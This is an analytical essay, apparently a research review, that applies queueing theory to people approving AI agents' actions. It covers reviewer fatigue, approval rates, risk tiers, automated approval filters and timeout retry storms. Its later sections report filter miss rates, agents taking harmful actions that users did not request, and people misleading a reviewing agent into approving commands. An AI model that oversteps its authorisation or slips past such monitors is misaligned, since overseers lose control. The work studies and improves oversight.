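The agent doesn't know whether the records contain what it needs, so each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the information is there, and a search finds it half the time when it is, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If that fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point another search is no longer worth doing.

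Wang and colleagues prove that having other work can give an agent reason to ask sooner. Their example uses the same settings as the one about withdrawn questions. A search has an even chance of success, and the person is available half the time. A period's delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. An agent with no other work should search first, because the expected cost is 3.10, compared with 3.30 for asking first. With one unit of other work, asking first has a slightly lower expected cost than searching first. The agent loses no time if the person answers while it is working, whereas a search would have taken the place of the work.

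The extra work therefore makes the person more likely to have to answer. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, one more unit of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried. As with withdrawn questions, the agent's calculation leaves out the delay to the other agents.

### An order that depends on who else is waiting

If agents can't judge the delay their questions impose, the overseer's software could at least score each question for urgency and put the highest first. Wang and colleagues show that no score calculated from a task alone is always right. Their counterexample has three tasks and a person who answers one question per period, while the other agents can search.

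- Task A costs 4 per period of delay, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer.
- Task B costs 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance.
- Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person can answer it.

A search costs 0.01, and a notification and its answer together cost 0.1. The table shows the expected total cost of the two best choices for the first period.

| First period | Only A and B | A, B and C |
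|---|---|---|
| Person answers A while B searches | 6.10 | 7.65 |
| Person answers B while A searches | 6.135 | 7.36 |

With only A and B, the first period costs 5 for delay and 0.11 for the search and the answer, whichever agent the person answers first. If the person answers A, there is a 90% chance that B's search fails and B needs an answer in the next period, at a cost of 1.1. If the person answers B, there is a 25% chance that A's search fails, at a cost of 4.1. The expected extra cost is 0.99 if A goes first and 1.025 if B does, so answering A first is slightly better.

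With C added, the first period costs 5.61 whether the person answers A or B, but the later costs differ. If the person answers A first, there is a nine in ten chance that B and C will both need the person afterwards, at a cost of 2.2. Otherwise the cost is 0.6, and the average is 2.04. If the person answers B first, A's search succeeds three times in four and leaves only C, at a cost of 0.6. Otherwise A and C both remain, at a cost of 5.2, and the average is 1.75. B should now go first, although nothing about A or B has changed, because A's chance of finding its own answer is worth more when another agent needs the person's time.

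### A price for each pair of tasks

The exact solution takes all the tasks into account at once, and the number of cases to consider grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate the cost of sharing for two tasks at a time. They work out the lowest cost of each pair when the two tasks share one person, and subtract the lowest cost of each task with a person of its own. The difference is the pairwise price of attention:

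price for tasks i and j = cost of i and j sharing one person − cost of i alone − cost of j alone.

If only the person can answer and neither agent has other work, the less urgent task goes second and waits for the person's next appearance. The price is the average length of that wait multiplied by the less urgent task's delay cost per period. If the person is available half the time, the wait averages two periods. When delay costs 4 per period for one task and 1 for the other, the price is therefore 2 × 1 = 2. It serves the same purpose as the 31-minute charge in the hidden queue, but it applies to two particular tasks at a particular moment, whereas the 31 minutes are an average over a steady stream.

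Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates future cost by adding the prices of all pairs to the costs of the single tasks. In each period, it chooses the combination of questions, searches and work with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost. They prove that the policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When no search can succeed any more, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

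Comparing tasks in pairs can miss a bottleneck that only larger groups create. For example, twelve equally urgent tasks might each have nine periods of other work and need one answer from a person who is always available. Any two of them can get their answers long before they need them, so every pairwise price is zero at first and waiting seems harmless. But answering all twelve takes twelve periods, three more than the other work lasts. A version of the policy that put off questions in such ties cost 43% more than the optimum. The remedy is to have the person answer a question now whenever answering now and later look equally good.

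On 864 test cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 1.87% above it in the worst case. Wang and colleagues also compared the policy with three simple rules. Its average cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task first, 31% lower than asking in random order, and 29% lower than finishing the other work, searching once and then asking. The test cases came from the model itself, and the policy knew all the probabilities, so the 0.07% gap shows that pairs approximate the full calculation well but doesn't show how well the model describes an office.

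### Scores for robots that need help

Scores for single tasks remain attractive because they are easy to calculate. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, use them to assign operators to simulated delivery robots. Each robot moves through a city from one waypoint to the next and sometimes gets stuck until an operator helps. The researchers treat the problem as a restless bandit, a scheduling problem in which the options keep changing even while nobody attends to them.

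A robot's score is the imagined charge per period of help at which taking the help and going without it are equally good. At a lower charge the robot should take the help, and at a higher one it should go without. This method again uses charges for attention, here to rank the robots, and operators go to those with the highest scores. Adding a robot doesn't change the others' scores, and the time needed to calculate the scores grows only in proportion to the number of robots.

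Dahiya and colleagues could calculate the best policy for up to four robots and two operators, and in those tests the score-based method came within 13% of it. The method did less well with more robots per operator, which is the situation of a single overseer. In larger tests it beat all the alternatives. The worst of these sent operators only to robots that were already stuck, much like an overseer who looks at agents only when they ask for approval.

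These results are consistent with the three-task example. In this model, a stuck robot can't free itself, while an agent that finds the answer in its records leaves the person more time for the other agents. Wang and colleagues accept that approximate scores can be useful, especially scores that change with how busy the person is.

### Agents that share a goal

One objection is that customers in a queue compete, but agents that work for the same programmer share the goal of getting her work done. There seems to be no game between them. Naor allowed for such a case, in which one decision maker controls all the customers and acts for the common good. That decision maker would impose the best limit.

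A common goal isn't enough, though, if each agent still does its own calculation. The twenty agents that wait 22 minutes for answers worth 40 could all be trying to save the programmer as much time as possible. Each would find that asking saves her 18 minutes, but would leave out the delay its question causes the other nineteen.

Wang and colleagues tested this directly. One of their comparison policies, like their own, aims to minimize total cost across all tasks, but it estimates the future as if each task had its own person. It asked too often and searched too little. The effect was small in the 864 cases, where its total cost averaged 1.24% above the optimum, although the worst case was 21% above. In further simulations, the effect grew with the number of tasks. The pairwise policy's total cost was 2.3% lower than the separate policy's with four tasks and 12.1% lower with 48. Separate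 calculation may therefore be good enough for a programmer with three or four agents.

A case study with real language-model agents supports the same conclusion. Each agent had four suppliers and had to choose the cheapest one that could meet a deadline the agent didn't know. It could search packets of six documents, at most one of which gave the binding deadline, or ask a scripted person who always answered correctly. The agents, which ran on an OpenAI model, chose the right supplier all 640 times, so any difference in cost came from when they searched and when they asked.

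When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies led to the same actions and the same cost. When the person was available only a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy reduced cost by 11.2% on average. An expensive search with a 24% chance of success wasn't worthwhile for a single agent, so under the separate policy nobody searched and all four agents asked the person. The pairwise policy led to 3.6 searches and 3.0 questions per group of four, because a successful search also freed the person to help another agent. With only ten groups in each setting and a standard deviation of 27% between groups, the average saving means little by itself. The model's prediction of a 9.4% saving is better support.

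The objection does hold for the remedy. Agents with a common goal have no reason to exaggerate their urgency, and one designer can add the same charge to all of them. This changes when the agents work for different people who share a reviewer, since each owner wants their own agents' requests reviewed first. *Optimal incentive-compatible priority pricing for the M/M/1 queue* (1990) derives prices for users with different delay costs. Under these prices, the users' own choices of how much to send and at what priority maximize total value.

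### What a central controller has to know

A controller that decides for all agents needs a lot of information. In the model of Wang and colleagues, this includes how much work each task has left, how often its searches have failed and whether its question is already waiting. The controller also needs the penalty for delaying each task, the chances that the records contain the answer and that a search will find it, and how often the person is available. Calculating the decision is easier, and took 44 milliseconds for 48 tasks on a personal computer.

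Wrong estimates can cancel the benefit. When Wang and colleagues gave the controller incorrect probabilities in 144 four-task cases, its average cost above the optimum rose from 0.10% to as much as 0.74%. The worst case was 10.3% above the optimum. The separate policy did better, at 0.53% on average, when the controller underestimated the person's availability by 20 percentage points. A controller that makes this error will have agents search for information the person could have given them immediately.

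Approval requests add an unknown that is harder to estimate, the damage an unreviewed action might do. If the controller uses the agents' own estimates, their overconfidence will carry over into its decisions. The person could instead set a figure for each type of action, which takes time but only has to be done once.

A cruder controller needs much less information. In the hidden queue, the best mean reply time depends only on the value of an answer and the length of a review. Software could monitor reply times and raise the charge whenever they exceeded about nine minutes, without knowing how many agents there were or how often they had questions. Some companies already do something similar by hand. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents pass cases to a person according to thresholds that the company can adjust when staff are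 short.

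## The view that fewer actions should wait for a person

Even with replies in nine minutes, the overseer would have to review about 23 requests an hour, or more than 180 in an eight-hour day. The calculation behind that rate assumes that the last review of the day is as careful as the first. Some researchers and developers doubt this. They think the overseer will stop reviewing carefully before the requests run out, and that a short queue may only mean the overseer is approving everything at a glance. They would let most actions go ahead without approval and have the overseer review only the few that could do real damage.

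Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They trace approval fatigue, the loss of attention that Anthropic's engineers noticed in people who keep clicking "approve", to overseers' working conditions. The overseer of an agent is usually also its user, with a job of their own to finish. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them. Routine decisions encourage quick, habitual thinking, and people find it hard to switch to slow, careful thinking in the middle of a task. Someone who has approved forty harmless commands will therefore find it hard to notice that the forty-first is different.

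### A simulated reviewer who tires

If a reviewer becomes less careful as requests pile up, there should be a best number of requests to send. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, looked for that number using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold went ahead, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

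This reviewer catches every danger in the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

reliability at review n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

If C is 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards. The missed actions in the table include both those the filter let through and those the tired reviewer approved.

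| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to review | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from people, so the table shows what would follow if reviewers tired in this way. The curve assumes that reviewers start out perfect, which overstates their ability, and that they never recover from fatigue. If a break restored the reviewer completely, then with a break after every C reviews, it would be best to review everything.

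The result also depends on the order of the requests. In a long run of reviews, an extra one near the start moves every later one a step down the curve. Forty of those later reviews lose two percentage points each, or 0.8 of a perfect review in total, so the extra review is worthwhile only if its action is at least 80% as likely to be dangerous as those behind it. An extra review at the very end doesn't affect any others, so it can only help. If the overseer could take the riskiest actions first, reviewing everything would therefore never be worse than reviewing only some actions. But requests arrive throughout the day, and reviewing harmless ones in the morning uses up attention that a dangerous one may need in the afternoon.

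The best shares are as high as 64% to 72% because the filter did poorly on these hard cases and had to flag nearly all the safe actions to catch every dangerous one. Ordinary work contains far more plainly harmless actions, so the best share there is probably much lower. It also isn't always clear which actions are dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles, the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45.

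### How closely people read what they approve

Developers' own figures suggest that people rarely refuse permission requests. Anthropic reported, in describing how it built its automated checks, that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates prove little by themselves, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would accept them too. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which shows that they can say no, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

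Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that measured errors directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop fits a curve like Turan's, but Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything, while five out of six fresh testers missed the danger. Fatigue explains only a small part of that failure, so a shorter list would not have fixed it. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, with nothing to lose, and Anthropic was testing the case for its own product.

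In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over months as they reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and reviewers left 22% fewer comments per review on particular lines of code. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of the reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues interpret these changes as signs of a growing backlog and less inspection of each item.

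It could also mean that the agents got better. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which rules out reviewers becoming more lenient overall but fits better agents and approval out of habit equally well. Reviewers also have less to comment on when they approve. Yu and colleagues concede that they can't show which explanation is right because they had no measure of the code's quality.

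Patent offices provide a cleaner test of time pressure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of patent examiners who got fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid. Because the office's rules cut the time per application, the rise in grants is less likely to reflect better applications.

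In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people seldom volunteer this. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

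Some prompts would mislead even a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who were confident while they missed silent defects. They ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, so more time would not have helped them much.

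*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence against simply cutting the number of prompts. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a scripted assistant through 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw only 10.9 prompts on average, but their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, and when it asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the first group.

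The session took about eleven minutes, too short for anyone to tire, so it is weak evidence about how people answer the 180th request of the day. It shows that people don't automatically answer more carefully when they get fewer prompts. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action's consequences, and more than a third of the actions they saw were overreaching. They caught far more than Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the rarity of dangerous actions and the wording of requests may matter as much as the number of requests.

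### A busy overseer has reason to check less

Donmez and her colleagues found that busier drone operators were slower to notice problems. Bartolucci and Vivo show that even a reviewer who never tires or loses concentration should check less when the queue is long.

Their reviewer glances at a piece of work and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. An error that escapes costs K. Review removes the remaining risk at a rate κ, so the first minutes catch most and later ones less. A minute of the reviewer's time has a price θ, which includes the delay to everyone else in the queue. The reviewer should stop when another minute would save less than it costs. It follows that work with a risk below

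θ / (κK)

should get no review at all, and that anything riskier should get

review time = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ).

In the off-switch example, an action has a 20% chance of doing damage of 30 units, and each waiting agent loses half a unit per minute of delay. If review removes risk at a rate of 1 per minute, 37% of the risk remains after one minute. When only the agent under review is waiting, θ is 0.5 and the best review time is two and a half minutes. When ten agents are waiting, θ is 5 and the best review time is eleven seconds. Any action with a risk below 17% then goes through unread, compared with 2% when one agent is waiting.

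The value of the reviewer's time depends in turn on how much the reviewer decides to check, and Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the point at which the two are consistent. In their example, a shift towards riskier work raises the threshold for checking from 10.6% to 32.9%. Riskier work demands more review, so the queue lengthens, and the reviewer lets more through just when more of it deserves a check. An overseer who reasons this way accounts for the delay that separate agents impose on each other and ignore, but reviews less carefully as a result.

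The saving may not last, because people must later spend time repairing some of the missed errors. Suppose that an overseer who receives 0.4 requests a minute cuts every review from two minutes to one, and that as a result 4% of requests turn into harmful actions that each take 20 minutes to repair. The overseer's average time per request, including repairs, still falls from 2 minutes to 1.8. But the mean wait rises from 4 minutes to 13, because every repair holds up the whole queue. If each repair took 30 minutes, the average time per request would also be higher than before.

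Bartolucci and Vivo use the same reasoning to ask when AI assistance shortens a queue. They compare people who do all the work by hand with people who check AI drafts and repair the errors they miss. Assistance shortens the mean wait only if

(1 + c²ₐ) / (1 + c²ₕ) < (τₕ / τₐ)² × (1 − ρₐ) / (1 − ρₕ),

where τ is the average human time per task including rework, c² measures how uneven that time is, ρ is the load, and the subscripts stand for AI-assisted and by hand. The left side is the added unevenness. The right side is how much of it the time saved can pay for.

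In one example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, review takes half an hour and 15% of drafts need rework later, which brings the average total to 51 minutes per task. Although AI saves time on average, it can lengthen the queue. If doing every task by hand would fill 50% of the person's time, the mean wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. The two waits are equal at 76%, and at 90% AI cuts the wait from five hours to about three. For an overseer who skims, the left side of the inequality is 5.7 and the right side is 1.7, so the queue gets longer.

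### Sending the overseer fewer requests

If a long queue makes careful review irrational, and a reviewer is unlikely to manage it over a long day anyway, the obvious remedy is to send fewer requests. Risk tiers do this by sorting actions according to the damage they could do. In Claude Code, reading and searching files never needs approval, and edits inside the project folder go ahead because the programmer can undo them later. Commands, web access and changes elsewhere need a further check. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which only 720 went outside the sandbox.

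People already sort requests in roughly this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If tiers removed nine of every ten questions in the running example, an agent would work for 180 minutes between questions instead of 18, and fan-out would rise from 10 to 91. But the remaining questions are the hard ones, and if each took six minutes instead of two, fan-out would be 31.

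Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend batching, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and submits all its changes together. Suppose an agent saves up five questions and asks them all at once after every 90 minutes of work. If the batch takes ten minutes to review, the reviewer's load stays the same, and the agent waits a fifth as often but five times as long each time. If related changes are easier to judge together and the batch takes six minutes, fan-out rises from 10 to 16. This works only if the agent can keep working for 90 minutes without the answers.

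Reviewing actions after they happen removes the wait and suits any action the overseer can undo. The overseer can go through the finished work when they have time, but the amount of reviewing doesn't fall unless they check only a sample. A bad edit also takes more work to repair if the agent has spent hours building on it.

Automated approval removes the most actions from the human queue. A separate model reviews the actions that the tiers leave undecided. In OpenAI's sample, it approved all but seven of the 720. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, also gives a blocked agent the reason for the block, so that it can try something else. Auto mode brings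 in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Auto mode has changed the queue described at the start, in which Claude Code asked before it ran each command. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

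Bartolucci and Vivo's model also gives the share of tasks that must take a cheaper route before an overloaded queue can settle:

share > (load − 1) / (arrival rate × human time saved per task).

At 36 requests an hour and two minutes each, the overseer has 72 minutes of review work per hour, a load of 1.2. If an automatically checked request takes an average of half a minute of the overseer's time, mostly for later repairs, the load falls below 1 only when more than 22% of requests are checked automatically. If repairs take as much time as the reviews would have, the load stays at 1.2 however many requests are checked automatically.

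A limit on the load per reviewer restricts the agents instead. In the running example, pausing three of the ten agents reduces the load to 64% but loses nearly two agents' work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes fixing the rate at which agents may refer decisions to a person. An agent that sent too many requests would then be allowed to do less or would need a second approver. Narrowing what agents may do shortens the queue only if they drop the forbidden actions instead of asking about them, and a second approver adds review work. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calls for escalation when the workload exceeds reviewers' capacity, on the grounds that a signal nobody reviews is unmonitored.

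Limiting the overseer's load doesn't prevent fatigue. At a comfortable load of 64%, the overseer completes 19 two-minute reviews an hour and passes the fiftieth in under three hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi therefore also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts. Some of their other proposals deliberately slow the overseer down, for example by asking what evidence would change the overseer's mind. If such questions doubled the review time, the mean reply time with ten agents would rise from 6 minutes to 22, unless the agents also asked for approval less often.

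### What automated approval lets through

Developers have published some error rates for these filters. Anthropic's complete filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's reviewing agent caught 90.3% of invented cases of this kind, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled it into approving commands.

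A stricter filter would miss fewer dangerous actions but send more actions to a person. The first stage of Anthropic's filter, used alone, missed 6.6% of the 52 cases and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and every flagged action goes to the overseer, the first stage flags about 860 of 10,000 actions, nine of them dangerous. The complete filter flags about 48, eight of them dangerous. At two minutes per review, flagging the ninth dangerous action takes the overseer 27 more hours, and after that many reviews the overseer might well approve it anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that the choice of a filter's settings should take into account how many cases people can review.

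In Anthropic's comparison with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. A second comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and people who give agents riskier work may favor one mode over the other.

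In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that filters distinguish permitted from forbidden actions better when the user has stated the limits in the request. The user then spends a minute setting those limits at the start instead of answering a question at each step.

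Clear consent doesn't help if the command does more than the user knows. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases that auto mode allowed. In one, a tool the user had asked the agent to run for a deployment also overwrote the program's source code. In the other, a requested database update also deleted three tables. A person reading the same commands would probably have approved them too. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command on a copy first and giving the filter a short report of what changed, which took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision.

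Whether a filter makes an agent safer therefore depends on how carefully the person it replaces reviews actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews and manually approves every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' results suggest that few people are that careful, at least with single commands.

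### Practice and responsibility

A person who rarely has to decide may also decide badly when they do have to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw on Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Bainbridge observed that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about the situation when they have to step in. An overseer who hears about three actions in 10,000 has little practice or context for judging each one. Sending fewer requests to reduce fatigue may therefore weaken the skills that regular involvement maintains.

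Regular involvement need not mean answering more prompts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that overseers should regularly do some of the underlying work without AI, and that employers should plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them. One planted request for every twenty real ones would add about 5% to the load. It would also help measure how many dangerous requests an overseer misses, which the approval rate can't show because real dangers are too rare.

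Some supporters of this view reject the reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, because using a search engine doesn't involve authorizing a chain of actions while it is under way. Much of their evidence on lost skill comes from other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing, and from people's own accounts. This evidence is a reason to test overseers regularly, but it doesn't show how many requests a person must review to stay in practice.

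Responsibility is harder to preserve than skill. In the design in *Law at the Speed of AI*, software records the name of the person who gives each approval, so that an organization can trace a careless approval to that person. If a filter allows an action, there is no approver to name. But a recorded name guarantees little about how well the person reviewed the action, and the proposal doesn't address the quality of their judgement. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that when the load stays above 1, reviewers or their organizations still answer for errors in work that nobody had time to examine properly.

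An organization that relies on filters can instead hold someone responsible for the tiers and the filter's settings. That person can take time to study a few hundred past decisions, but can't answer an agent that needs a decision now. When auto mode has blocked a Claude Code session too often and no user is attached to it, the program ends the run before anyone can answer the agent.

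## What happens to a request after its agent stops waiting

An agent's request can stay on the overseer's list after the agent stops waiting, because the agent's timeout and the list are often handled by different programs. The request is removed only if someone has written software to remove it. The hopeful view of timeouts is based on models of telephone exchanges, where callers who hang up leave the queue and so always shorten the wait for the others.

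If the software removes a request from the queue when its agent stops waiting, the request is withdrawn. If the request stays in the queue, it is stale, and the overseer may spend two minutes on an answer that no agent is waiting for. The agent may also ask again, which adds a second copy behind the first. Depending on which of these happens, the same timeout can shorten the queue, leave it unchanged or make it grow without limit.

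### The same timeout with and without withdrawal

Suppose 27 requests an hour reach one overseer at random moments. Review times are exponentially distributed with an average of two minutes, and the overseer takes requests in order of arrival. Each agent gives up if its review hasn't started after ten minutes. The load is 0.9, so without timeouts the average wait would be 18 minutes.

If expired requests stay on the list and the overseer reviews them anyway, the timeouts make no difference to the queue. The standard formula for the simplest open queue then gives the share of requests that are still waiting when the timeout arrives. With arrival rate λ, service rate μ, load ρ and timeout T, it is

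s = ρ × e^(−(μ − λ)T) = 0.9 × e^(−0.5) = 0.55.

Agents get no answer in time for 55% of requests. The overseer completes 27 reviews an hour, but only about 12 of them reach an agent that is still waiting. The overseer spends half of every hour on the other 15, whose agents have already stopped waiting.

If each request leaves the list when its agent gives up, the share that goes unanswered is

s × (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρs) = 0.11.

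The overseer now completes 24 reviews an hour, all of them in time, and has a fifth of the hour free. The average wait is 4.3 minutes. An overseer whose list includes stale requests works harder and gives half as many useful answers.

Stale requests do even more damage in the closed loop of agents and overseer, because an agent that gives up and leaves its request behind can have any number in the queue, instead of the one it would have if it waited for its answer. The twenty agents from the earlier table work for 18 minutes between questions. Once the backlog is longer than ten minutes, each agent waits ten minutes and moves on, so together they send 43 requests an hour. The overseer can review only 30, so the backlog grows by 13 an hour and every answer comes too late. With these settings, the backlog eventually grows without limit for any team of fifteen or more.

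A late answer can still be useful. The overseer may be able to undo an action the agent took without approval, or the agent may be able to return to one it dropped. But a late approval can do harm. An overseer who approves a database change at noon may not know that the agent proposed it at ten, before another agent altered the same table.

### Requests that are sent again

An agent that repeats its request adds to the load that made it time out. A rough calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose every request that times out stays on the list, and its agent sends a new copy. Let r be the load from new questions alone and ρ the total load, including copies. In a steady state,

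r = ρ × (1 − ρ × e^(−5(1 − ρ))),

where 5 is the timeout divided by the average review time. The term after the minus sign inside the outer brackets is the share of requests that time out.

The right-hand side peaks at 0.59, when the total load is 0.72. If new questions take up more than 59% of the overseer's capacity, or about 18 an hour, no total load satisfies the equation. Each round of timeouts then produces more copies than the overseer can handle, and the queue grows without limit.

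| New questions per hour | Unanswered in time if withdrawn | Unanswered in time if left on the list | If sent again, with old copies left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2% | 4% | 5% of copies time out in the normal state |
| 21 | 5% | 16% | No steady state |
| 27 | 11% | 55% | No steady state |
| 36 | 22% | Eventually all | No steady state |

At 15 questions an hour, half of capacity, the equation has two solutions. In the normal state, agents send about 16 requests an hour and wait 2.2 minutes on average. The other solution is a tipping point at a total load of 86%. If a surge pushes the load above that level, timeouts generate enough copies to keep the load rising even after the surge ends. Below that level, the load falls back to normal.

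This approximation treats copies as fresh arrivals at random moments. A real copy arrives exactly ten minutes after the last one, when the queue is probably still long, so the 59% is too optimistic. The approximation also assumes that agents never give up for good, that late answers don't count, and that each copy takes a full review, which makes it too pessimistic if the overseer recognizes copies or the agents accept late answers. The normal state is also less secure than the equation suggests, because random arrivals alone sometimes produce a surge. Even without copies, a queue at half load would reach ten requests after about 136 hours of work on average.

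The limit also depends on the timeout's length. It falls from 59% of capacity to 47% with five-minute timeouts and rises to 71% with twenty-minute timeouts. Shorter timeouts therefore make the queue worse when agents repeat their requests, although they help when expired requests leave the queue.

When agents ask 15 questions an hour and the overseer can review 30 requests an hour, a one-hour lunch break is enough to start a backlog that keeps growing. Suppose each agent repeats its question every ten minutes until it gets an answer. By the end of the break, agents have asked 15 questions and sent each one between three and four times on average. The queue then holds about 52 requests, which will take an hour and three quarters to review. An agent that asks a new question at that point will send ten more copies before the overseer reaches the first. The backlog grows even if agents accept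 late answers, because once waits pass 20 minutes they send each question at least three times, which adds at least 45 requests an hour.

If each new copy of a request replaced the old one, the overseer would return to 15 requests, which would take half an hour to review. New requests take up only half of the overseer's time, so the queue would be clear after about an hour.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

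Computer engineers have met this problem on a much larger scale. Bronson and colleagues called it "metastable failure" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update, overloads a system, and something in the system's normal operation keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. In a retry storm, programs keep the system overloaded by automatically repeating requests that have timed out.

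*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 21 metastable failures found in hundreds of public incident reports, and one more from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. In December 2021, for example, a routine expansion at Amazon Web Services (AWS) overloaded its internal network. Connections timed out, programs retried them, and the retries caused more timeouts. The failure lasted over nine hours and disrupted airlines and payment systems. An outage at IBM lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures.

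These counts are weak evidence of how often retries cause trouble, because companies mainly publish reports on severe outages. Huang and colleagues also had to use judgement when reports gave few details. The cases are better evidence of how systems recover. Removing the trigger wasn't enough, and in more than half of the cases engineers had to reduce the load, for example by dropping requests. One database cluster that normally ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity did recover by itself once the trigger was gone.

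Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, show that the effect depends on retries. Without retries, the simplest queue either drains, if the load is below 1, or grows, if the load is above 1. They simulated a server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received 9.5. Programs waited nine seconds for a reply and retried three times. After a burst of 200 seconds at about twice the normal rate, the queue was still full ten minutes later. Reducing arrivals to eight a second let it recover quickly.

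A second example is closer to the overseer at half load. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server with the same capacity that received only five requests a second, with a five-second timeout and up to five retries. They raised arrivals to 15 a second for ten minutes, then returned them to five. The server stayed overloaded for the remaining half hour of the simulation when its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered when the queue could hold only 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so a request at the back times out, whereas a queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds. A test on real AWS infrastructure, with artificial work, produced much the same failure.

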